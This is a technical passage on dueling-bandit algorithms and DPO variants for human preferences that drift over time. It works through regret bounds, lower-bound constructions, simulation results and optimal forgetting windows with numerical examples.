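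With S fixed, quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the average regret. If preferences keep changing at a steady rate, S grows with T. With one change every L comparisons, S is about T/L and the average regret is about √(K/L), which doesn't depend on T. For L = 100,000 and K = 10, it stays at about 0.01. A developer in this position can't lower the average regret by collecting labels for longer, but can by collecting them faster, because more comparisons then fall between changes.

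### The proof, block by block

The argument follows the sum of one player's weights through a block during which the benchmark is a single arm j. The sum can grow only about as fast as the player wins. Arm j, meanwhile, has at least a fraction α/K of the total weight near the start of the block, thanks to the sharing, and grows with its own estimated wins. Since one weight can't exceed the sum of all of them, j's wins can't exceed the player's by much. The difference has two main parts. Catching up from the smallest possible weight costs about ln(KT)/η once per block, and exploration and noise cost about ηK in every round. Over all S blocks, up to constants,

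regret ≤ S · ln(KT)/η + ηKT.

A higher learning rate makes the learner recover faster but adds noise. Ignoring the logarithm, the best rate is η = √(S/(KT)), which makes both terms √(SKT). A learner that doesn't know S can set η = 1/√(KT), which makes the first term S√(KT).

Kleine Buening and Saha call advance knowledge of S "highly impractical", and later algorithms don't need it. But a rough guess still works fairly well. In the example with S = 10, the two terms are 10,000 each when the learner knows S. If it assumes 1 or 100 instead, one term rises to about 32,000 and the other falls to about 3,000, so the sum increases by only 74%.

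Kleine Buening and Saha also object that S counts changes among inferior arms, but the lemmas behind the theorem only require the benchmark arm to stay the same within a block. The preferences can otherwise change arbitrarily. A learner that knew how often the Condorcet winner would change could therefore use that number to set η, without counting other changes.

For gradual drift, the proof divides time into equal blocks of length L. Within each block, it replaces the moving benchmark with one fixed arm, which adds regret of at most about L times the variation in that block, or VL in total. By the previous result, competing with these fixed arms over all T/L blocks adds T√(K/L). The two terms are equal at L = K^(1/3)(T/V)^(2/3). In the example, that gives about 215 blocks of 4,600 comparisons each, and each term is about 46,000.

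The substitution is safe if the best arm of a round is the best reply to every opponent, as it is under the Bradley-Terry model, but it can fail with cyclic preferences. If rock always beats scissors, scissors always beats paper and paper always beats rock, the preferences never change, so V is zero. But any learner still has regret of at least 0.25 per round against a benchmark that may choose the best reply to each pair the learner plays. The result for gradual drift therefore needs a benchmark that changes only when preferences change.

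### Why no algorithm can do much better

Saha and Gupta prove lower bounds of the same order as their upper bounds. In each block of their construction, one randomly chosen arm is the Condorcet winner and beats every other arm with probability 1/2 + ε. A decoy arm, which is the same in every block, loses to the winner but beats each of the remaining arms with probability 1/2 + ε. The remaining arms are evenly matched, so comparing them with each other gives no information.

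With K = 10, S = 10 and T = 1,000,000, the hardest value of ε is around 0.01. Distinguishing a 51% win rate from 50% takes on the order of 1/ε² = 10,000 comparisons, and the learner has ten arms to examine. By the time it finds the winner, the block of 100,000 rounds is over and a different arm becomes the winner. The learner loses about ε per round, for a total of εT = 10,000, which matches the upper bound.

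The proof in the preprint sets ε too large, which makes the negative term in its last inequality larger than the positive one. Making ε sixteen times smaller fixes this without changing the order of the bound. Kolpaczki and colleagues provide independent support by proving a lower bound of order √(SKT) for weak regret, which counts only the regret of the better of the learner's two arms. Weak regret is never larger than the average over both arms, which Saha and Gupta use, so the lower bound also applies to their measure.

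Adjusting ε to keep the total variation within V gives a lower bound of (KV)^(1/3)T^(2/3) for gradual drift. *A Relative Exponential Weighing Algorithm for Adversarial Utility-based Dueling Bandits* (2016) gives a lower bound of order √(KT) for static regret.

These results don't settle whether one learner can have the best static and the best dynamic regret at once. In the example, DEX3.P picks an arm at random in about 0.5% of its draws and DEX3.S in 2%. The extra exploration finds new winners sooner but is wasted if none appear. For ordinary bandits, Qian and Wei (2026) show in *Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses* that an adversary who reacts to the learner's choices can force any learner with static regret of order √T to have dynamic regret of order S√T. The adversary improves an arm the learner rarely picks, then makes it worse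 again as soon as the learner detects the change. The bound for DEX3.S with unknown S has the same dependence on S and T.

If the changes don't depend on what the learner does, Qian and Wei's algorithm achieves both optimal rates, up to logarithmic factors. When a neglected arm becomes good, a learner that finds it outperforms every fixed arm for a while, and this gain offsets the regret from exploration. But the algorithm must be given S, and it needs noiseless losses, which rules out labels from raters who disagree with one another.

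### The simulations

Saha and Gupta compared their algorithms with random choice and with REX3, an earlier algorithm that has a static guarantee but no dynamic one. REX3 also runs EXP3 against itself, but with a single set of weights for both arms. According to *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (2018), REX3 raises the winner's weight and lowers the loser's after each duel, and leaves them unchanged after a draw.

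The static experiments used ten arms and up to a million rounds. Each win probability started at a random value between 0 and 1 and changed every round by a normally distributed step with a standard deviation of 0.002. The static regret of both DEX3.P and REX3 grew roughly as √T, and DEX3.P did better in long runs.

Saha and Gupta tested DEX3.S on abrupt changes by keeping the probabilities constant within each of ten blocks and changing them between blocks by steps with a standard deviation of 0.05. Dynamic regret again grew as √T. DEX3.S beat DEX3.P and REX3 only slightly, and only in long runs. In a separate experiment with V = 10, its regret grew as T^(2/3), as the theorem predicts. Saha and Gupta note that REX3 came close to DEX3.S in dynamic regret, even though REX3 has no dynamic regret guarantee.

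The abrupt changes in this test were rather mild. After all the steps, a typical probability had moved by about 0.15, while the starting values were spread from 0 to 1. An arm that began well ahead would often have stayed ahead, which leaves a learner that tracks the best arm with little advantage over one that doesn't. REX3 also never stops exploring. With Saha and Gupta's setting, it draws an arm at random about 0.4% of the time in a million-round run. The experiments are therefore good evidence that DEX3.S performs consistently with its theorem, but weak evidence that it is needed. A complete reversal after a long stable period would be a harder test, because recovery time would then depend on how much weight the old winner had built up. None of the experiments used human raters.

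### From ten arms to a language model

DEX3.S keeps one weight per arm for each player, so the developer must be able to list the arms. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, which makes a bound that grows with √K too large to be useful. The developer also couldn't explore by picking answers uniformly at random, since nearly all of them are gibberish. A developer could use the algorithm to choose among a few finished models or system prompts, but that is a much smaller task than training a model.

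A later paper, *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback* (2026), lets the learner choose from a continuous range of options instead of a list. It bounds dynamic regret by order T^(3/4) · √(1 + P/D), where P is the total distance the benchmark moves and D is the width of the range. At T = 1,000,000, ignoring constants, the bound is about 0.03 per comparison for a fixed benchmark and 0.1 for one that moves ten times the width. The result requires the loss to be convex in the option chosen, but a neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters.

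DEX3.S also does not take prompts into account. A developer could run a separate copy for each prompt, but the copies would share no information. With 1,000 prompts, ten candidate answers to each, and a million labels in all, each copy gets 1,000 labels. If S = 10, each copy's regret bound is √(10 × 10 × 1,000), or about 316, before constants and logarithms are included. That averages 0.32 per comparison, compared with 0.01 if all million labels were for a single prompt.

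The same independence holds between responses. The learner infers nothing about C from a comparison of A with B, so errors from outdated labels can't spread to other responses as they do in a linear reward model. However, the learner has to try every response, and keep trying them all to notice when one improves. Later algorithms for linear models combine shared features with some form of forgetting.

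The objective also has no KL penalty. The benchmark always plays the best arm, however unlikely that arm is under the reference policy. If the reference policy gives ten responses equal probability, always giving one of them incurs a KL penalty of τ ln 10, or 0.23 at τ = 0.1. A learner with no regret in DEX3.S's sense could therefore do badly on the KL-regularised objective that RLHF developers use. It would also gain nothing from the quadratic loss that leads to logarithmic regret under a fixed oracle.

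Finally, DEX3.S updates its weights after every label, but developers collect labels in large batches. In the smallest example for Theorem 3 of Xiong and colleagues, a batch has 25,900 labels, so a million labels would allow 39 updates. A developer could sum the estimates from a batch and apply them in one update, but Saha and Gupta's proof requires ηĝ(k) to be at most 1 in each update. At η = 0.001, summing over one such batch would make this value about 13 for an arm that wins half its comparisons. Saha and Gupta leave delayed labels and problems with contexts, such as prompts, to future work.

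## Adapting to an unknown amount of change

The best bounds for DEX3.S require the learner to know S or V in advance, but a team collecting labels knows neither. Kleine Buening and Saha were the first to remove this requirement for dueling bandits. Their algorithm, ANACONDA, eliminates arms that lose, then brings them back at random times to check whether preferences have changed.

Frequent checks waste comparisons on bad arms, while rare ones leave an outdated winner in place for a long time.

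### How random replays find a new winner

ANACONDA runs in episodes, and every episode starts with all K arms active. In each round, the algorithm draws two arms at random from the k active ones. It then estimates the margin of every pair (a, b) as

δ̂(a, b) = k² · y − 1/2 if it drew a and b in that order, and −1/2 otherwise,

where y is 1 if a won and 0 if b won. The chance of drawing any given pair is 1/k², so the estimate is correct on average. ANACONDA eliminates an arm when a rival's estimated margins over it, summed over any stretch of n rounds with n at least K², exceed

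C · log T · K · √n,

where C is a constant. Random noise very rarely produces a sum this large, so a Condorcet winner almost certainly survives for as long as it remains the winner. With ten arms and a rival that leads by 0.2, elimination takes 2,500 rounds if one ignores C and the logarithm. Including the logarithm for T = 1,000,000 raises this to about 477,000 rounds, so the calculations below show how the method scales and do not predict actual delays.

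In round s of an episode, for each length m = 2, 4, 8 and so on, ANACONDA starts a replay of m rounds with probability 1/√(ms). A replay makes all K arms active again and eliminates arms using only the comparisons made since it began. When the replay ends, ANACONDA returns to its previous active set. It also keeps a list of the arms it has not eliminated during the episode, whether in a replay or not, and starts a new episode once this list is empty.

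These probabilities keep the regret from checking low. An episode of a million rounds contains on average 2,000/√m replays of length m, which means 250 replays of 64 rounds but only about four of 262,144 rounds. A replay adds regret of order K√m because it has to eliminate the bad arms again, so each length contributes about 2,000K. Short replays quickly detect large changes, and long ones detect small changes that take many comparisons to confirm.

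In the earlier example for DEX3.S, A beats B 70% of the time for 500,000 rounds, and then the preference reverses. With ten arms, ANACONDA at that point starts a replay of at least 4,096 rounds about once every 14,000 rounds. Such a replay is long enough to eliminate A, if we again ignore C and the logarithm. A pooled estimate would continue to favor A for another 500,000 rounds.

Algorithms of this kind already existed for ordinary bandits, but their proofs compare every arm with one reference arm that has done well throughout the episode. This does not work for duels, because an arm may nearly tie with the reference arm, and the reference arm with the winner, while the winner beats the first arm by a wide margin. Kleine Buening and Saha therefore need the current winner itself to be active, which a replay that starts after a switch guarantees until the next switch.

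### What ANACONDA guarantees

Suppose every round has a Condorcet winner, and let S count the winner's switches. ANACONDA's dynamic regret is then at most of order

K · √((S + 1)T) · (log T)³.

Changes among the other arms don't count toward S. Kleine Buening and Saha give an example with three arms in which A beats each of B and C with probability 0.55 in every round, while B and C take turns beating each other with certainty. The preference matrix changes in every round, but S is zero.

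With K = 10, T = 1,000,000 and ten phases (nine winner switches), ANACONDA's bound is about 32,000 before constants and logarithms, which is no better than the bound for DEX3.S when S is unknown. ANACONDA's bound is lower when there are more phases than arms. With 100 phases, it is 100,000, compared with 316,000 for DEX3.S.

The logarithms are a serious weakness, since (log T)³ is about 2,600 at a million rounds. Even with a constant of 1, the full bound for ten phases falls below the worst possible regret, T/2, only after about two trillion comparisons.

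Saha and Gupta's lower bound of order √(KST) also applies when S counts winner switches, because their construction changes the winner at every switch. ANACONDA therefore has the best possible dependence on S and T, up to logarithmic factors, but its dependence on K is too large by a factor of √K.

### Shifts that no arm survives

Even a count of winner switches can exaggerate the difficulty. If B overtakes A by a small margin for a few hundred rounds and A then recovers, a learner that ignored the episode would lose very little.

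Kleine Buening and Saha therefore adapt a stricter measure from ordinary bandits. An arm a has significant regret over the rounds from s₁ to s₂ if

Σ δ_t(a*_t, a) ≥ √(K(s₂ − s₁)),

where a*_t is the Condorcet winner of round t. With ten arms, an arm that loses to the winner by 0.1 in every round reaches this threshold after 1,000 rounds. A significant shift occurs once every arm has had significant regret over some stretch since the previous shift. Until then, at least one arm is safe, meaning that a learner could have played it throughout without losing much.

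The number of significant shifts, S̃, can be much smaller than S, so a bound of order √(KS̃T) would be attractive. In *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, Suk and Agarwal (2023) prove that no algorithm can achieve this bound if the only assumption is that every round has a Condorcet winner.

### The fair-coin example

Their proof uses three arms and two preference matrices with opposite winners. The number ε is positive but smaller than 1/√T.

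| Comparison | Probability under P⁺ | Probability under P⁻ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 beats 2 | 1/2 + ε | 1/2 − ε | 1/2 |
| 2 beats 3 | 1/2 + ε | 1/2 − ε | 1/2 |
| 1 beats 3 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

Arm 1 is the Condorcet winner under P⁺ and arm 3 under P⁻. Before each round, an adversary tosses a fair coin to choose the matrix, and the learner doesn't see the result. Whichever pair the learner compares, each arm wins with probability 1/2, independently of all earlier labels. The labels therefore contain no information about the arms.

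Arm 2 is still a good choice because it loses to the winner by only ε. Its regret over n rounds is εn, which is less than √n, so it never reaches the threshold for significant regret. There are therefore no significant shifts, and a bound of order √(KT) would limit regret to about 1,700 over a million rounds.

Arms 1 and 3 are each the worst arm in half of the rounds and lose by 1/2 in those rounds, so each has an average loss of 1/4. Since regret averages the losses of the two arms in a comparison, each draw of arm 1 or 3 adds 1/8 to the regret on average.

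In a second instance, arms 2 and 3 swap names, so arm 3 is safe. Every label is still a fair coin toss, so the expected number of times the learner draws each arm is the same in both instances. Let N₁, N₂ and N₃ be these expected numbers, which sum to 2T. Expected regret is at least (N₁ + N₃)/8 in the first instance and at least (N₁ + N₂)/8 in the second. These bounds sum to at least 2T/8, so in at least one instance the learner's expected regret is at least T/8, or 125,000 for a million rounds.

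Suk and Agarwal reach the same constant by a slightly longer argument. Adding a third instance in which arm 1 is safe raises the bound to T/6. A learner that picks arms at random would lose the same amount, apart from terms in ε, so no algorithm can reliably do better than random choice against this adversary.

This example does not contradict the bounds in terms of S and V. The coin changes the matrix in about half of all rounds, and each change switches the winner and moves the probability that arm 1 beats arm 3 by 1, so S and V are both about T/2. Substituting this into √(KST) gives more than T, so the bound holds but is vacuous. Only the number of significant shifts is small enough to make the problem look easy.

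This is arguably not preference drift in the ordinary sense. A fixed oracle under which all three arms are evenly matched would produce labels with the same distribution, and every choice has zero regret under that oracle. If two teams of raters with opposite tastes take turns at random, a developer could reasonably treat them as one divided population. The impossibility result matters to a developer who wants to satisfy whichever team is present in a given round.

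That developer could avoid the result by recording which team gave each label. Arm 1 always beats arm 3 with one team and never with the other, so a few comparisons would distinguish the teams' preferences. If each team instead labeled for long periods, S would be small and ANACONDA's bound would apply.

### Two conditions that rule the example out

Both papers obtain bounds in S̃ by requiring more order in the preferences. In every round there must be a ranking of the arms, which may change from one round to the next. For any three arms ranked i above j above k, two conditions must hold:

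- strong stochastic transitivity (SST): δ(i, k) ≥ max{δ(i, j), δ(j, k)}
- the stochastic triangle inequality (STI): δ(i, k) ≤ δ(i, j) + δ(j, k).

For any three ranked arms, SST requires the margin between the top and bottom arms to be at least as large as each of the margins between adjacent arms. STI requires it to be no larger than the sum of those two margins.

The fair-coin matrices satisfy SST but violate STI, since arm 1 beats arm 3 by 1/2 although the margins of arm 1 over arm 2 and arm 2 over arm 3 sum to only 2ε. Suk and Agarwal also construct a pair of matrices that satisfies STI but violates SST. The safe arm is always last but loses to each of the other two by only ε. One of those two beats the other with certainty, and which one wins changes at random. The same argument gives regret of at least T/8, so neither condition is sufficient alone.

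Together, the two conditions allow the learner to judge an arm c through an intermediate arm b:

δ(a*, c) ≤ 2δ(a*, b) + δ(b, c).

If b is close to the winner and c is close to b, then c is also close to the winner. In the fair-coin example, with arm 2 as the intermediate arm under P⁺, the left side is 1/2 and the right side is 3ε.

### Bradley-Terry preferences satisfy both

Let g(z) = σ(z) − 1/2, so the margin between two responses is g applied to their reward difference. Suppose the reward of i exceeds that of j by x, and the reward of j exceeds that of k by y, where x and y are nonnegative. Then the margin of i over k is g(x + y).

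Because g is increasing, g(x + y) is at least as large as both g(x) and g(y), which gives SST. For positive z, the slope of g decreases as z grows, so g is concave there. The increase from x to x + y is therefore no larger than the increase from 0 to y. Since g(0) = 0, this gives

g(x + y) ≤ g(x) + g(y),

which is STI. With rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0, for example, the two steps have margins of 0.099 and 0.146, and the margin between top and bottom is 0.231. That is larger than either step but smaller than their sum of 0.244.

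Any increasing, symmetric function of the reward difference satisfies SST but not necessarily STI, although Kleine Buening and Saha suggest that it would satisfy both. If margins grew as the square of the difference, two steps of 0.2 would each have a margin of 0.04, but the full difference of 0.4 would have a margin of 0.16. This exceeds the sum of the two smaller margins, 0.08, and so violates STI. The logistic function satisfies STI because it is concave for positive differences.

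The proof uses the rewards of only one round, so it holds even if every reward changes in every round. The positive results therefore cover a Bradley-Terry oracle with drifting rewards, while the impossibility result concerns more general preferences.

However, the oracle as a whole must follow the Bradley-Terry model in each round, which is a stronger requirement than every rater following it. In the earlier example of three groups whose rankings form a cycle, each group could follow the model with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. In the pooled probabilities, each response would beat the next in the cycle 50.5% of the time, so there wouldn't even be a Condorcet winner.

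### A smaller cost for many arms

Under SST and STI, ANACONDA has regret of order K√(S̃T), up to logarithmic factors. The factor K arises because the algorithm estimates every pair separately. Suk and Agarwal reduce it to √K with METASWIFT, which uses similar random replays but chooses pairs differently.

METASWIFT always plays a candidate arm and draws only the opponent at random from the active set. Each possible comparison then has probability 1/k instead of 1/k², so the estimates are much less noisy. With ten arms and a margin of 0.2, elimination takes 250 rounds instead of 2,500, ignoring constants and logarithms.

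Earlier algorithms with a candidate arm gradually learned a ranking, but here the ranking may change in every round. METASWIFT instead adds up how well each arm would have done against the whole sequence of past candidates. When an arm's total exceeds a threshold of order √(Kn) over some stretch of n rounds, it becomes the new candidate. The resulting regret is of order

√(K(S̃ + 1)T) · (log T)³,

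and the algorithm does not need to know S̃. For gradual drift, the same algorithm has regret of order √(KT) + (KṼ)^(1/3) T^(2/3), again up to logarithms. Here Ṽ is a narrower version of V that includes only changes in the current winner's probabilities.

Suk and Agarwal tested this in simulations with ten arms, 50,000 rounds and Bradley-Terry preferences in which each arm beats the next one down two thirds of the time. Each change randomly reordered the arms. The table shows average total regret over 50 trials. Interleaved Filtering is an older algorithm designed for fixed preferences.

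| Algorithm | No changes | Four changes |
|---|---|---|
| METASWIFT | 3,048 | 3,346 |
| ANACONDA | 4,863 | 5,331 |
| Interleaved Filtering | 140 | 14,142 |
| Random pairs | 18,688 | 18,684 |

Changes hardly affect the two adaptive algorithms, but when nothing changes, METASWIFT has about 22 times the regret of Interleaved Filtering. On these figures, METASWIFT is the better choice if the chance of four such changes, rather than none, is above about 21%. Suk and Agarwal tuned the constants of all the algorithms on similar simulated problems, so the results are not evidence about the much larger constants in the theorems. Interleaved Filtering would also compare better if the drift were milder than a complete reordering.

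### Fixed preferences hide the difference

Suk and Agarwal note that when preferences are fixed, the optimal regret is of order √(KT) for any preference matrix with a Condorcet winner, and assuming SST and STI does not improve this rate. When preferences change but no shift is significant, regret can stay of order √(KT), up to logarithms, if SST and STI hold, but it can grow in proportion to T if there is only a Condorcet winner.

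This affects the choice between reward models and general preference models. A theorist who compares them under a fixed oracle may conclude that dropping the Bradley-Terry assumption does not worsen how regret scales with T. Under drift, the assumption helps more, because it lets a learner infer from a few comparisons that an arm is safe.

The bounds discussed so far all require a Condorcet winner in every round, so none of them applies if preferences are cyclic. Nash policies exist in that case, but Kleine Buening and Saha leave open what benchmark a dynamic regret bound should use.

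### Scoring by average win rate

The Borda score of an arm is its average probability of beating an arm drawn uniformly at random. A Borda winner, an arm with the highest score, always exists, even when preferences are cyclic. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* (Suk and Agarwal, 2025) uses the Borda winner as the benchmark for changing preferences.

The Borda winner may differ from the Condorcet winner. In the example where A always beats B and C 55% of the time, A's Borda score is 0.53, while whichever of B and C is ahead scores 0.65. The Borda winner therefore changes in every round, while A remains the Condorcet winner. How much preferences have drifted depends on which winner the developer cares about.

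For Borda regret, Suk and Agarwal's bound is of order (KS̃)^(1/3) T^(2/3), up to logarithms, where S̃ now counts significant switches of the Borda winner. The learner doesn't need to know S̃. The bound grows faster than √T because an arm's score depends on its results against poor opponents, which the learner must keep showing to raters. If the learner uses n of the w rounds in a stretch for such comparisons, it loses a constant amount in each of them and about √(K/n) in each of the others. The total, n + w√(K/n), is smallest when n is about K^(1/3)w^(2/3), and summing the minimum total over equal stretches gives the bound.

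The paper's weighted version replaces the uniform average with

b_w(a) = Σ w(c) · P(a, c),

where the weights w(c) sum to 1. Equal weights give the Borda score. If all the weight is on the Condorcet winner, an arm's shortfall in score equals its ordinary dueling regret, so the framework covers both benchmarks. By the result of Munos and colleagues, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward also ranks responses by a score of this kind, with weights equal to the frequencies at which the developer samples the opponents.

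The right weights depend on the unknown Condorcet winner. Suk and Agarwal handle this by assuming that one arm beats every opponent by at least as large a margin as any other arm does, which is a weaker condition than SST and STI together. That arm then has the highest score under all weights. Under this condition, regret against the Condorcet winner is of order S_approx^(1/3) (KT)^(2/3), up to logarithms, where S_approx counts approximate winner changes.

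The table compares the adaptive bounds for K = 10 and T = 1,000,000, with the relevant count of changes set to 10. It omits constants and logarithms.

| Result | Condition in every round | Changes counted | Order of the bound | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANACONDA | Condorcet winner | Winner switches | K√(ST) | 32,000 |
| ANACONDA | SST and STI | Significant shifts | K√(S̃T) | 32,000 |
| METASWIFT | SST and STI | Significant shifts | √(KS̃T) | 10,000 |
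| Borda | None | Significant Borda switches | (KS̃)^(1/3) T^(2/3) | 46,000 |
| Weighted Borda | One arm with the largest margins | Approximate winner changes | S_approx^(1/3) (KT)^(2/3) | 100,000 |

The last bound is the largest when the counts are equal, but it is smaller than ANACONDA's if only ten of more than 100 winner switches count as approximate changes. The fair-coin matrices satisfy the last bound's condition, so S_approx must be nearly of order T for those matrices. Otherwise, the bound would contradict the impossibility result.

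### Extensions in 2025 and 2026

*DAL* (2025), a framework for ordinary bandits, replaces random replays with a regular schedule of forced exploration. It takes an algorithm designed for fixed rewards, reserves a share of the rounds for this exploration, and restarts the algorithm when a statistical test detects a change in those rounds. The additional regret comes from the forced exploration and the delay in detecting changes. A labelling team could plan more easily for a regular schedule than for replays of random length, but the result is for numerical rewards, not comparisons.

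For language models, a method must handle a different set of possible responses for each prompt. *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* gives an algorithm that allows the set of options to change each round. Its regret over T rounds is of order P^(1/3) T^(2/3), up to logarithms and factors that depend on the number of features, where P is the total distance that the reward parameter moves. But the algorithm requires an upper bound on P in advance, so the result doesn't cover an unknown amount of change.

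*Nonstationary Generalized Linear Bandits with Discounted Online Mirror Descent* (2026) covers link functions such as the logistic. For gradual drift, its regret bound is of order d^(3/4) P^(1/4) T^(3/4)/√κ, where d is the number of features and κ is the slope constant. For abrupt changes, the bound is of order d^(2/3) Γ^(1/3) T^(2/3)/κ^(1/3), where Γ measures the number of changes. The algorithm's computation and memory per round stay constant, whereas METASWIFT has to check sums over many past intervals.

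*Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) studies a setting closer to human comparisons, where the learner can show several options at once and their number may vary between rounds. Its Borda regret bound for adversarial preferences is of order K^(1/3) T^(2/3) (log K)^(1/3). This guarantee is static, however, because the benchmark is a fixed arm.

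## Discounting old comparisons and budgeting for faulty ones

A developer training a language model cannot keep retesting every possible response the way dueling-bandit algorithms retest their arms. The developer can instead change how much each comparison counts in training, either by giving old comparisons less weight or by assuming that some labels are faulty and limiting the damage they can do. Which method is better depends on why early and late labels disagree, and that cannot be determined from the labels alone.

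### A discount factor in the DPO loss

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapt DPO to preferences that drift. They let the Bradley-Terry reward depend on the date, so a response a beats b in time step t with probability σ(r(x, a, t) − r(x, b, t)). The developer has a dataset in which every comparison has a date between 1 and T − 1, and wants a model that suits the raters of the present date T. Non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO) multiplies each comparison's term in the DPO loss by a power of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

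−Σᵢ γ^(T − tᵢ − 1) · log σ( τ log(π(aᵢ⁺ | xᵢ)/π₀(aᵢ⁺ | xᵢ)) − τ log(π(aᵢ⁻ | xᵢ)/π₀(aᵢ⁻ | xᵢ)) ).

Here tᵢ is the date of comparison i. Labels from the latest time step have weight 1, those from the step before have weight γ, and so on. As γ approaches 1, the loss becomes ordinary DPO.

With γ = 0.95 and equally many labels in each step, all past labels together weigh at most as much as 20 steps of new ones, however long collection has lasted. If preferences reverse completely, the new labels outweigh the old ones within about 14 steps, whereas a pooled estimate would need as many new labels as it already had old ones.

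### What the bound covers

The theorem of Son and colleagues assumes a policy that is log-linear in d features. The developer must know a limit P on the total distance that the reward parameter moves. Every time step must contain a similar number of comparisons, and the reference policy's responses must vary in every feature direction. With the discount factor

γ = 1 − √(P/(dT)),

the shortfall in expected reward at date T is, up to logarithms, of order d · √P · n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons. Offline methods with a fixed oracle achieve n^(−1/2). Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many comparisons instead of four.

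The proof splits the estimation error into a learning error, which comes from having finitely many noisy labels, and a tracking error, which comes from using labels generated under earlier parameters. A stronger discount increases the learning error and reduces the tracking error.

As stated, the bound can't hold for every drift that the assumptions allow. Suppose preferences stay constant through date T − 1 and reverse at date T. The parameter has moved a finite distance, but no label reflects the new preferences, so no method's error can tend to zero as n grows. The proof seems to fail where it compares two sums over time without the amount of drift at each date, then applies the result with those amounts included. This is valid if the drift is spread evenly, but not if it comes late.

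For evenly spread drift, the theorem's inequality gives a learning error of order √(d(1 − γ)) and a tracking error of order √d · P/(T(1 − γ)). Setting 1 − γ = (P/T)^(2/3) makes the two errors equal, at √d · (P/T)^(1/3). With a fixed number of comparisons per time step, this error falls as n^(−1/3), faster than the published rate. The recommended discount is stronger than necessary for long datasets.

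### Tests with simulated drift

Son and colleagues first simulated a problem with eight parameters, 16 possible responses and 20 comparisons in each of 100 time steps. The parameter stayed constant for 33 steps, rotated 90 degrees over the next 33, then stayed constant again. For this path P is about 3.1, so the theorem's formula gives a γ of about 0.94. NS-DPO ranked more than 80% of test pairs correctly for every γ between 0.5 and 0.97, so the choice of γ within that range hardly mattered. A version that used only the most recent comparisons did about as well with a window of 33 steps, the length of the final stable stretch, but got worse with longer windows.

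They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on three datasets with 100 time steps each. Accuracy is the share of new pairs that the trained model ranks in line with the preferences at time step 101.

| Dataset | Simulated drift | Training pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA, survey questions on global issues | Gradual, from US opinion to German, Japanese or Brazilian opinion | 10,000 | NS-DPO above 60%, DPO about 55% |
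| UltraFeedback, general chat prompts | Sudden, from one reward model to another at step 51, 66 or 81 | 10,000 | NS-DPO ahead by up to about 20 points |
| Helpful-Harmless, prompts that may invite unsafe answers | From a helpfulness score to a safety score, sudden or gradual | 15,000 | NS-DPO ahead by up to about 20 points if sudden, over 10 if gradual |

The weights explain much of the UltraFeedback result. In the hardest version of the experiment, the two reward models disagree on every training pair, so every old label is the reverse of the correct one at test time. The next table shows how much of the data supports the new preferences.

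| Switch at step | New labels as a share of all labels | New labels as a share of total weight (γ = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 93% |
| 66 | 35% | 84% |
| 81 | 20% | 65% |

DPO follows the majority of labels, so it learns the old preferences when the switch comes late. NS-DPO gives older labels less weight, and it learns the new preferences in all three cases because the new labels hold most of the weight. If the switch came at step 88 or later, the old labels would still hold most of the weight, and NS-DPO would probably learn the outdated preferences too.

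Son and colleagues tried writing the time step into the prompt instead of changing the loss, but found no meaningful gain over DPO on the survey data. The model had never trained on a prompt with time step 101, so it had to extrapolate how preferences would continue.

When preferences did not change, NS-DPO matched DPO. This is encouraging for a developer who doesn't know whether its raters' preferences have drifted, but it doesn't show that discounting is harmless. With γ = 0.95, discounting 100 steps raises the sampling error by around 60%, to about what 39 unweighted steps would give. The test set had only 500 pairs, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, and a small drop in accuracy would have been hard to detect.

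The evidence has other limits. None of the labels in these experiments came from people, and accuracy measures how well the model ranks existing responses rather than the quality of the responses it generates. For the Helpful-Harmless data, the researchers also chose γ based on when the switch happened, using 0.91 for a switch at step 51 and 0.76 for one at step 81. A developer who knows when the switch happened could discard the earlier labels, but the language-model experiments don't include that baseline.

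### The best window and the error floor

A calculation for a single pair of responses shows how much a learner should forget. Suppose A beats B about half the time, and this probability moves by v with every label, always in the same direction. The learner averages the latest n labels. The standard error of the average is 1/(2√n). The average label in the window is n/2 labels old, so the bias is vn/2. Without the factors of 2, the total error is

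1/√n + vn.

The two terms are equal when n = v^(−2/3), and each is then v^(1/3). The error is smallest when the window is 0.63 times this size, but it is only slightly lower there than at n = v^(−2/3).

If the probability shifts by 0.1 over 100,000 labels, the shift per label, v, is one in a million. The best window is then about 10,000 labels, with an error of about 0.01. The table keeps the factors of 2 that these estimates drop.

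| Labels in the window | Sampling error | Bias | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.0005 | 0.016 |
| 3,000 | 0.009 | 0.0015 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 30,000 | 0.003 | 0.015 | 0.018 |
| 100,000 | 0.002 | 0.050 | 0.052 |

A window that is three times too long nearly doubles the error, while one that is three times too short barely increases it. A developer who is unsure about v should therefore err toward a shorter window.

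The error can't fall below 0.01 unless v falls, because labels older than the latest 10,000 only add bias. If raters' preferences change with calendar time, collecting labels faster reduces v. But the minimum error scales with the cube root of v, so halving it requires eight times as many labels per week.

The floor is also higher when labels are spread over many questions. If the same 100,000 labels cover 100 unrelated pairs, each pair gets only 1,000, and its probability moves 100 times as far between consecutive labels. The best window is then about 460 labels per pair, and the floor is about 0.05. Shared features help by letting a label on one pair inform the estimates for others.

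Discounting old labels exponentially, by a factor of γ per label, gives the same sampling error and average age as a window of 2/(1 − γ) labels, so the 10,000-label window corresponds to γ = 0.9998.

Under the KL-regularised objective, the loss grows with the square of the error, which is why regret can be logarithmic under a fixed oracle. The quantity to minimise is then

1/n + v²n².

The best window is still of order v^(−2/3), but the floor is of order v^(2/3)/τ, where v^(2/3) is 0.0001 in the example. Over T labels with a total drift of V = vT, regret is of order V^(2/3) T^(1/3), compared with V^(1/3) T^(2/3) for absolute errors, and both grow much faster than log T.

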